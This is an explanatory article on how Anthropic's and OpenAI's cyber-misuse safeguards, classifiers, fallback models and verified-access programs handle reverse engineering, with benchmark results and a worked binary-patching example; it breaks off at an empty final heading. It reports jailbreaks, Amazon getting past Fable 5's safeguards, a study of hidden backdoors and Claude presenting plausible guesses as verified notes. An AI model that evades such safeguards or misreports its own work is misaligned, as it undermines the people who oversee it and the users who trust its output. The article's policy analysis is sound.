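# How AI Cyber Misuse Policies Should Treat Legitimate Reverse Engineering

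## What reverse engineering is and how AI services block requests

Reverse engineering is the study of a finished program or device to learn how it works, usually without its source code or design documents. People do it to repair machines, connect products from different companies, keep old software running and find out what malware does. Security researchers and attackers both use it to find flaws, which researchers want fixed and attackers want to exploit.

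AI models now do a good deal of reverse engineering. The companies that run the strongest models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of GPT), block or limit requests that could help with hacking. These limits affect repairers and hobbyists as well as intruders. Judging where the limits should lie requires knowing what a reverse engineer does with a program.

### From source code to binary and back

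Programmers write software in a language such as C. A compiler translates this source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and the resulting file is called a binary. Firmware, the software that controls a device's hardware, usually reaches the customer only as a binary.

The translation keeps only what the processor needs. It drops comments, and it drops variable names because the processor works with memory addresses and registers, which are small storage slots on the chip. A named constant becomes a bare number, and a record with labelled fields becomes a run of bytes. Function names can remain in a table attached to the file, but companies often remove that table before release.

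Take an invented function from the power software of a laptop, which has to decide whether to charge a battery:

```c
struct battery { int maker; int cycles; };

/* Charge only our own batteries, and only until they wear out. */
int battery_ok(const struct battery *b)
{
    if (b->maker != OUR_ID)          /* OUR_ID is 77 */
        return 0;
    return b->cycles < MAX_CYCLES;   /* MAX_CYCLES is 500 */
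}
```

A compiler for an ordinary PC processor can reduce this to twenty bytes:

```
31 c0 83 3f 4d 75 0c 31 c0 81 7f 04 f3 01 00 00 0f 9e c0 c3
```

A disassembler turns those bytes back into the processor's own instructions, called assembly language. The job is largely mechanical, since each instruction has a fixed encoding. (The notes after the semicolons are for the reader; no disassembler supplies them.)

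```
      xor   eax, eax                 ; result = 0
      cmp   dword ptr [rdi], 77      ; compare first number with 77
      jne   done                     ; different: leave with 0
      xor   eax, eax
      cmp   dword ptr [rdi+4], 499   ; compare second number with 499
      setle al                       ; result = 1 if 499 or less
done: ret
```

The word "battery" has gone, and the compiler has rewritten "less than 500" as "499 or less". A decompiler goes a step further and reconstructs something close to C:

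```c
bool FUN_00101140(int *param_1)
{
  if (*param_1 != 0x4d) {
    return false;
  }
  return param_1[1] < 500;
}
```

The decompiler has recovered all the logic (0x4d is 77 in hexadecimal), but the function's name is only its address and the battery has become a list of integers. Somebody still has to work out that the first integer identifies a manufacturer. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a function that finds the largest number in a list, where "max" and "arr" in the original become "iVar2" and "param_1". The paper adds that most decompiler output does not compile.

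A debugger helps with that, because it runs the program, pauses it at a chosen instruction and displays the contents of registers and memory. If the program is paused at the first comparison with a third-party battery attached, the two numbers might be 31 and 212. With the laptop maker's own battery, the first number becomes 77. These two runs make it fairly clear that the first number identifies the battery's maker. Overwriting the two-byte jump, 75 0c, with instructions that do nothing then lets the laptop charge any maker's battery while still rejecting worn ones.

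*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into stages drawn from studies of professional analysts. An analyst identifies the file type and processor, maps the program's structure, follows the branches, recognizes the central algorithm and writes down the conditions an input must satisfy. For the laptop, the first number must be 77 and the second must be below 500. The analyst builds something, such as a patch, only after these stages.

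### How an AI model drives the tools

A model can do most of this through Ghidra, a free disassembler and decompiler from the US National Security Agency. The model usually connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside programs. With *GhidraMCP*, an open-source plug-in, the AI application sends each call to a small bridge program, which forwards it to Ghidra. The model has 70 tools, including ones that decompile a function, rename it or search for vulnerabilities. Ghidra's output is added to the conversation, and the model uses it to choose its next call. angr's *MCP Server* offers much the same for another analysis program, and the user can see variables on screen as they are renamed.

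*Reverse Engineering with Claude* (2026), by the hobbyist zpqrtbnk, describes using Claude to reverse engineer *Masquerade*, a 1983 adventure game for the Apple II. zpqrtbnk ran the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer, and copied all 64 kilobytes of its memory into Ghidra. zpqrtbnk then asked Claude to make sense of the contents and keep organized notes. Within minutes, Claude had found the entry point, the tables of objects and characters, and the rules of movement.

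Then the author asked for a JavaScript version too early. The result looked right but was full of errors, because Claude had filled every gap in its notes with a plausible guess. Several days of automated comparison against the original fixed some bugs and introduced others. The author threw the port away and had Claude repeatedly check each note against Ghidra until the remaining gaps were trivial. The second port played correctly through the author's walkthrough.

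Professionals have run into similar trouble. When Archibald and Thijssen gave an agent direct control of Ghidra, it genuinely analyzed only 10 to 15 percent of the functions in large binaries and misremembered functions it had already worked on. Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine Claude and GPT models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, each with a hidden string to recover. On the hard puzzles, the models recovered the program's structure but got stuck trying to understand it, and a larger budget helped few of those runs succeed. These puzzles are much smaller than real firmware, and the models could recite some answers from the puzzle's description alone, so the scores may overstate their ability. Still, Ghidra produces the code listing for free without AI, so a rule that blocks the model withholds help with interpreting that listing.

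### Where a service can stop a request

In the strict sense, a "refusal" is the model itself declining a request. Developers train the model on requests to answer and requests to turn down, so its response depends on the text in the conversation, including any files and tool results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sorts security requests to its coding model by risk. The model answers low-risk requests in full, answers high-risk ones without the dangerous details, and refuses requests for outright harm, such as credential theft. The model cannot verify what users say about themselves, and some users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

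A classifier is a separate automated system that scores requests or answers and can block them regardless of what the model would have done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a classifier with two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic for anything related to hacking, using the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A second language model then examines what the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block. OpenAI pairs a fast topic filter with a slower reasoning model, which covers prompts, tool calls and answers.

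A classifier reads more than what the user types. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks extend to files, search results and stored memory. A listing from Ghidra can trigger a block even if the user typed only "continue".

OpenAI has published error rates for its reasoning monitor, measured on a deliberately hard test set that included earlier misses and borderline cases. The monitor caught 77.8 percent of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1 percent of its flags were correct. On the model's answers, it caught 88.8 percent, but only 24.1 percent of its flags were correct, so about three in four fell on lower-risk material. Everyday traffic contains easier cases and far fewer attackers, so these figures can't be used to infer the everyday error rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted more false alarms in order to miss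 less.

A flagged user may still get an answer. On most of its interfaces, Anthropic reruns a flagged cyber request from Fable 5.1 on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and labels the answer accordingly. The conversation then stays on Opus. A user who switches back may be flagged again, since the original request is still in the conversation. The switch depends entirely on the classifier's result and adds no information, but it makes a mistaken flag less harmful because a repairer still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. The gap between the models depends on the task. On Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers flag requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 scores almost exactly the same as Opus 4.8. OpenAI also routes some high-risk traffic to less capable models.

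Account-level enforcement draws on the longest record of activity. OpenAI tracks risk over time through strikes and expert review, which can lead to a warning, reduced access or a ban. After repeated flagged requests, it may apply extra checks to everything on the account, including requests unrelated to security. Enforcement can be broader for businesses that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that does not label its end users individually can temporarily lose access for the whole organization.

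An account's history reveals patterns that no single message contains, but someone who takes firmware apart for a living produces a suspicious-looking history just by doing the job. A developer who used AI agents to rebuild an old puzzle game from its binary warned on Quesma's website that sending disassembled code to a model might get an account flagged, as had happened to a friend. This is one second-hand report, but it is consistent with how the systems work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber check users' identity and work, then relax the safeguards for those they verify.

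### The same first steps

The central difficulty is that no layer has access to the user's laptop, the receipt for it or the contract that authorizes a security test. Someone who wants the laptop to accept a replacement battery and someone who wants to sabotage it both begin by identifying the file, decompiling it, finding the comparison that checks the battery and asking what the numbers mean. Their requests could match word for word until the last edit, which changes a few bytes in either case. One person removes the check on the battery's maker, and the other removes the check on its wear, so that the laptop goes on charging a battery it should reject.

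In a larger example from OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server in an emulated network was running a modified program, found a copy of that program, reverse engineered it and then broke into the server. A technician with an undocumented machine would take the same steps, except for the break-in.

People in the field call a request dual-use if its answer would help both an attacker and someone with a legitimate purpose. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic draws the line by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" An AI service can't determine this from the conversation alone, because anyone can claim ownership, and honest users seldom think to mention it when they paste in a function and ask what it does.

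Companies therefore rely on signs that tend to accompany good or bad purposes. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, reasoning that attackers are more likely to lack the source. That is probably true on average, but nearly everyone who repairs a device they did not build also lacks the source, and Anthropic concedes that some people search binaries for innocent reasons. Companies also classify the same activity differently. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware as a benign use, while OpenAI lists it among the uses that its Trusted Access program supports.

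A looser rule for the early steps also carries a risk. OpenAI warns of "mosaic decomposition", in which an attacker splits a campaign into many small requests that each look harmless. The disagreement over reverse engineering is largely about how much AI help with those early steps benefits an attacker who already has Ghidra, compared with how much losing that help harms everyone else.

### Legal is a different question from safe

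Whether an act is legal is a separate question from whether answering a request about it would help an attack. A policy that treats them as one question will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones.

When a company releases a security update, comparing the old and new binaries reveals which function changed, and the change points to the flaw. An administrator can ordinarily do this lawfully, on copies the organization has licensed, to judge how urgent the update is. An attacker can use the same comparison to build an exploit for machines that have not yet been updated. Anthropic cites this danger as a reason to block the automatic generation of exploits.

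Suppose someone owns an old game on disc and asks an AI service to help break its encryption so that it will run on a current computer. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the encryption without the copyright owner's permission unless an exemption applies, and buying the disc does not count as permission. But the AI's answer would not help anyone break into someone else's computer, and Anthropic places game modding, and even cheating, outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. A classifier would therefore be working correctly if it allowed the request, even though the disc's owner could be breaking the law.

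## Why AI companies restrict help with reverse engineering

AI companies restrict help with reverse engineering mainly because few people can read binaries, and that scarcity protects a lot of flawed software. An intruder who wants to get through a company's firewall seldom has the firewall's source code, so finding a new way in used to mean spending weeks with a disassembler or hiring someone who could do the work. If models do this work on request, anyone with an account can get it done.

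### What attackers get from a binary

Closed software is a common target. Of the 1,635 flaws in the main catalog of exploited software flaws, 46.5 percent come from vendors that release no source code, according to *SRE Bench* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models. The figure doesn't show how attackers found those flaws, and they will have found some by trial and error over a network, without reverse engineering.

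Vendors' updates also help attackers, because each one points to the flaw it repairs. Organizations often need days or weeks to install an update because they have to check that it doesn't break anything.

AI is making this harder by increasing the number of updates. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent fixes as AI finds more flaws. By November, major vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC now wants IT teams to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), but few organizations can do that with hundreds of fixes at once.

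A defender and an attacker may learn the same thing from a model, but the attacker can act on it sooner. An attacker needs one working flaw, while a vendor has to write a fix, test it and get it onto every affected machine. Many devices never receive the fix. NCSC official David Chismon expects AI to favor attackers in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

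Companies also restrict this help because wrongly helping an intruder can do more harm than wrongly blocking a technician. The technician loses some time and can still open Ghidra, while the intruder may get into every machine that runs the same program. A company can loosen a strict rule later, but it can't take back an exploit. Since the service can't reliably tell technicians from intruders, the cautious choice is to refuse both.

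That argument is strong only if models are good at reading binaries, because blocking models that are poor at it inconveniences technicians and protects very little.

### How well the models do it

At the start of 2026, AI agents were erratic at reverse engineering. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the software company Quesma. The team added backdoors, which are hidden means of access, to open-source network programs, including a web server and a DNS server. They compiled the programs without function names and gave AI agents two free reverse engineering tools, Ghidra and Radare2. In most tasks, the agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

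The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the backdoor 49 percent of the time, in cases where a skilled person could have spotted it fairly easily. On clean binaries, models reported nonexistent problems 28 percent of the time. In one failure, Opus 4.6 found the right function in a DNS server and identified that it ran a system command, but treated this as a normal feature without checking where the command came from, which was an outsider's network message.

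Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives full results for 26 models on 33 tasks. False alarms varied considerably, and one version of GPT-5.2-Codex solved 46 percent of the tasks without raising any. Grabowski and colleagues consider the models far from ready for practical malware detection, which they think needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001 percent. Attackers can tolerate far more errors, because they can usually just try again after a wrong guess about a flaw. Unreliable models may therefore be useful to attackers before they are useful to defenders.

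The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports a score of 72 percent on a group of tasks that combined reverse engineering, code analysis, cryptography and exploitation. The model completed none of the longer scenarios, which required carrying an attack through several stages. Irregular concluded that the model would mostly speed up moderately skilled operators and help experts with narrow subtasks.

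OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, a label for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out. It therefore delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale (Goldman, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, 2026).

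DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, points out that if a model read a program's source code during training, it can recognize the binary instead of analyzing it, so its score partly measures memory. All these scores share this weakness. Quesma's test was exposed to it because its programs were all open source. SRE-Bench, the test behind Vals AI's page, avoids it by using private programs. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the 19 programs, which average about 17,000 lines each, and compiled them in various ways to get 262 binaries. Some binaries include the kinds of protections that malware and commercial software use, such as code that decrypts itself only while running. Each binary comes with six automatically graded tasks, and every model gets the same tools.

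*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity (2026)*, the paper that introduced SRE-Bench in August, concluded that AI agents still struggled with binaries. In Vals AI's published results, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an average of 4.4 of the six tasks for network programs but only 2.1 for malware. Its most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that it never cracked.

Then OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0 percent of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes large gains on real software and hardware in which testers had planted no flaws. In December the UK's AI Security Institute added a simulated company network with strong defenses, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

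| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out what unfamiliar binaries do, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Recent ExploitBench (OpenAI) | Exploit browser flaws published June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach a security goal on real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry an attack through many stages | 27% | 59% |
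| Evasion (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Take over a defended network | Never | Every completed run |

Only SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering by itself. In the other tests, the model may have had source code or may not have needed any. Astra found one of the three new flaws that Irregular describes by reverse engineering a phone's system components. The flaw let an app with permission only to read text messages also change or delete them. Astra solved none of the challenges in FrontierCyber's hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its test, so its result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

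OpenAI's own experts went further than Irregular, using Astra to build working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore rated Astra "Critical", the level above High. With suitable tools, a model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra reviews and patches code for ordinary customers but refuses to write exploits, even just to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI plans to allow malware analysis and similar defensive work through its access programs, and it concedes that its checks will sometimes block legitimate work, including some that has little to do with security.

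A company in OpenAI's position can no longer justify loose rules by saying that its models are bad at this.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets a model run hacking tools and decide what to try next. Security testers had built these frameworks to probe networks with the owners' permission. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission.

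The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which said AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors had been under way since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI gave no count of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's short news summary, *FBI* (2026).

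These reports are good evidence that attackers now use AI widely, but much weaker evidence for restricting reverse engineering. The FBI lists activity such as mapping an organization's websites, probing login pages and trying passwords on many accounts, none of which requires reverse engineering. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Earlier in November, British officials noted that the jump in newly discovered flaws had not yet produced a matching rise in exploitation.

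The case for restricting binary analysis therefore rests mostly on what the tests suggest attackers could do next. That is a reasonable basis for caution, since waiting for damage would mean acting too late to prevent it. But the autumn attacks don't prove that refusing to analyze decompiled code would have stopped them.

According to the FBI's announcement, attackers may label their network traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A chatbot user's claim to have permission deserves the same doubt as those labels.

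### Open models and resold accounts

The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to AI services without permission. So many of the attackers were not using the leading companies' services in the way the companies' rules assume.

Blocking is harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. A refusal from Claude or GPT affects a repairer who pays for Claude and does not want to set up a private server, but not someone who runs another model on a rented computer. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Artex similarly kept spreading after the code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on October 8. According to ThreatRoundup, a later count found 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, and 7,596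 of them had first appeared after the removal, though some belonged to researchers.

However, open models were also worse at binaries, which limits the argument. On SRE-Bench, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did not complete all six tasks for any binary. In Quesma's test, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 each found 25 percent of the backdoors, about as many as a Claude model from September 2025 and half as many as the best models. An attacker looking for a new flaw in protected commercial software has less capable help when the strongest models refuse.

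The value of a block therefore depends on how hard the work is. A model that can find a backdoor in a large server a quarter of the time can surely explain the seven instructions that check a laptop battery. Blocking that explanation on Claude or GPT barely hinders an attacker and mostly affects honest users. Blocking a long, automated search for flaws in a hardened browser hinders attackers more, because open models are much weaker at that work. The gap will narrow as open models improve, so such a block gives defenders time, and its value depends on how well they use it.

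Resold access calls for a different response because it undermines bans and verified-access programs more than it undermines classifiers. A reseller presumably passes customers' requests through accounts at an AI company, so the company's classifiers still screen every request. But the account's history mixes the work of many customers, and an identity check covers only the person who opened the account. Companies therefore have reason to keep some content checks even on trusted accounts, and to watch for accounts whose activity seems to come from many people.

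### The June 2026 restriction

Companies also restrict this work because they fear government action if they don't. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, days after Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that officials worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration with concerns about the models' security. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to write small programs demonstrating security flaws.

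Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Its organizer, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" and that the problem Amazon had flagged did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Researchers added that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools, so the restriction might leave American defenders with weaker models than their opponents.

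Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and considered the requests in them defensive. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes her argument that defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and write a test that confirms the fix. She saw no way to remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing code.

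Her point is persuasive for people fixing their own code, because a useful test of a fix has to trigger the original flaw. It is weaker for requests that go on to turn the flaw into a reliable attack on someone else's machine. Stamos and Moussouris also have a stake in the issue because they work in the field the restriction hurt, though that work is partly why they know what the tools are for.

The letter's broader argument was that if a government punishes a company because its model can demonstrate a flaw, the safest course for every company is to remove that ability or block anything that resembles it. Anthropic had already said that no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a standard of zero failures would be impossible to meet. Companies that block too much get complaints from customers, but no order from the U.S. government.

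Despite the restriction, Anthropic went on to offer Fable 5.1 to customers, with the classifiers and the fallback to an older model described earlier. The company's rules give Moussouris's defenders part of what they wanted, though only for flaws in source code.

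## The access programs of Anthropic and OpenAI

A defender who needs more than source-code scanning can apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's verified-access program. In spring 2026, OpenAI presented reverse engineering as one of the main uses that verification would unlock. Neither company names it in the current description of its tiers, but both name malware analysis, which is reverse engineering of one kind of program. Security professionals therefore have a clear route to access, while people who reverse engineer software for other reasons have to work out whether the rules include them.

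### What Anthropic blocks by default

Anthropic's default restrictions depend on the model. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may flag exploit generation, "binary-based vulnerability scanning" and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Users can still scan source code for flaws and triage security problems. Anthropic calls the wider blocks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 "intentionally broad", and even people doing routine security work "should expect high fallback rates".

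Neither list includes reading a binary to learn how it works, so a request to explain a decompiled function should go through. Searching for bugs is harder to classify. Finding out why an old machine's controller crashes every few weeks requires looking through a binary for a flaw, and some flaws that crash a program also let an intruder in. Whether the work counts as vulnerability scanning then depends on what another person could do with the answer.

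Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifiers wrongly block requests more often than its other classifiers do. When a classifier blocks a request before any output appears, Anthropic still charges for it if the subject was biology, the development of large language models or the extraction of Claude's reasoning, because, it says, its false-positive rates are lowest in those categories. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point.

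Before October 2026, whether users could get past these blocks on Opus and Sonnet depended on the kind of activity. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two categories, neither of them for repair. "Prohibited use" covered work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk, and the Cyber Verification Program could not unlock it. The program could lift blocks on "high risk dual use", which covered work with real defensive value, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive tools. It had a single level of access, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days.

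### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The October version grades applicants as well as activities. Anthropic now offers three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect intruders, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing and simulated attacks, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
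| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access is open to security teams, other employees who regularly do security work, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. All three tiers cover Mythos models from 5.1 onward and Opus and Sonnet models from 5.5 onward, but not Fable. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 to give the public a Mythos-class model that blocks dual-use cyber work. A verified user whose work Fable's classifiers keep blocking therefore has to switch to another model, the strongest of which is Mythos.

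Individuals show a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. An organization seeking Defense Access also attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods and stop accepting long-lived keys.

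Red Team Access has more requirements, including background checks, organization-controlled devices, and proof that the applicant already does offensive security work. A testing firm can show a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can instead rely on a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic works with the US government to review every Specialized Access application in depth.

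The program requires data retention so that Anthropic can watch for misuse, but organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use it without retention for internal work. An organization that requests Red Team Access but qualifies only for the lower tier, Defense Access, gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its request. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

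Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The list names harms, whereas the earlier page named ransomware code. This change may allow a red team to write a harmless imitation of ransomware for a drill, though Anthropic does not say so. Approved users can still run into refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work.

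For people who work on other people's machines, the most important distinction is between internal and external use. Every tier covers internal use, which means security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. Security work for customers is external use and needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic approves managed services, in which the firm's own staff run the model and the customer receives only finished results that staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for some defensive products, as long as customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet have a way to approve products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic argued in its August announcement that most of the danger lies in direct access, because it lets a malicious user steer the model, which a user who receives only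 a patch or an alert cannot do.

In an earlier October text, Anthropic listed the factors that could keep an applicant from qualifying. The first was the nature of the work, and organizations whose main business is not defensive work may be ineligible. Anthropic also considers whether it can confirm who the organization is and the risk that someone could divert or compel access. It is more cautious when the work is mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. None of these factors concerns how harmless a given request is.

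### OpenAI's program, February to November 2026

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, the day it announced GPT-5.3-Codex's new safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of a dual-use request. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce friction from the safeguards, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited creating malware, stealing data and testing systems without authorization.

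On April 14, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less, with reverse engineering as a main feature. The change was in the model itself as well as in the monitoring around it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) highlights "binary reverse engineering capabilities" that let professionals examine compiled software without its source code. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, allow scans of source code for flaws but may flag scans of binaries. OpenAI's stated aims were to find malware, find vulnerabilities and judge how well a program resists attack. They did not include purposes outside security, such as working out how a printer communicates with a computer.

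Only the highest tiers of OpenAI's program got GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. The program as a whole was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verified themselves on a web page and enterprises applied for team access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic was far more restrictive at that point, giving its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

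Three weeks later OpenAI extended the feature to an ordinary model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists binary reverse engineering among the activities for which classifiers would block verified defenders less often. It distinguishes three levels of access, which OpenAI illustrated with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a program that exploited the flaw and offered a version scanner or detection rules instead. With verified access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try the exploit on a live machine.

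This example suggests that the middle level was permissive when people studied programs on their own computers, and became strict only when the work reached someone else's. OpenAI's help pages were less consistent. By June, OpenAI was listing reverse engineering under "authorized offensive testing", next to red teaming and exploit development, and saying that defenders might need the specialized model for it. Malware analysis appeared under both the defensive and the offensive headings.

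In August OpenAI renamed the levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, after its cybersecurity product suite. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the system-level safeguards around a general model, but the model still refuses the riskiest requests. Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work. On OpenAI's own set of advanced attack requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0 percent with Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent with Red. The test did not measure how often either level would explain an ordinary binary.

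The newest models have made Blue less useful. OpenAI now applies the tiers model by model:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
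| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although the August announcement had offered both tiers to approved individuals. An independent researcher can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as the general public. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, is more restricted still. OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI describes training it to stay within the scope that researchers set.

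Anthropic and OpenAI have more or less swapped policies on individual access since April. Anthropic now accepts individuals on ordinary paid plans into Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI reduces refusals on its best models only for organizations. Defense Access still excludes exploit development, so a lone researcher who wants to build an attack to demonstrate a flaw may not be able to get help from either company.

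OpenAI's conditions for individuals are also demanding. According to OpenAI, applicants need an eligible paid plan, a stricter account-security setting and an approved physical security key before they can start the identity check. They must be at least 18 and live in a region that the program covers. Support staff cannot overturn or explain a failed check. Someone who later removes their only approved key can lose access and has to verify again. After approval, reduced refusals are off until the user or the user's program turns them on, and cyber safety messages can still appear.

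OpenAI limits permitted work to defensive cybersecurity on systems, applications or data that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test or analyze. Users may not pass their access on to customers or build it into a customer's product. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate partner program that lets approved security firms use the models in products, managed services and customer engagements.

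### How a user learns of a weaker answer

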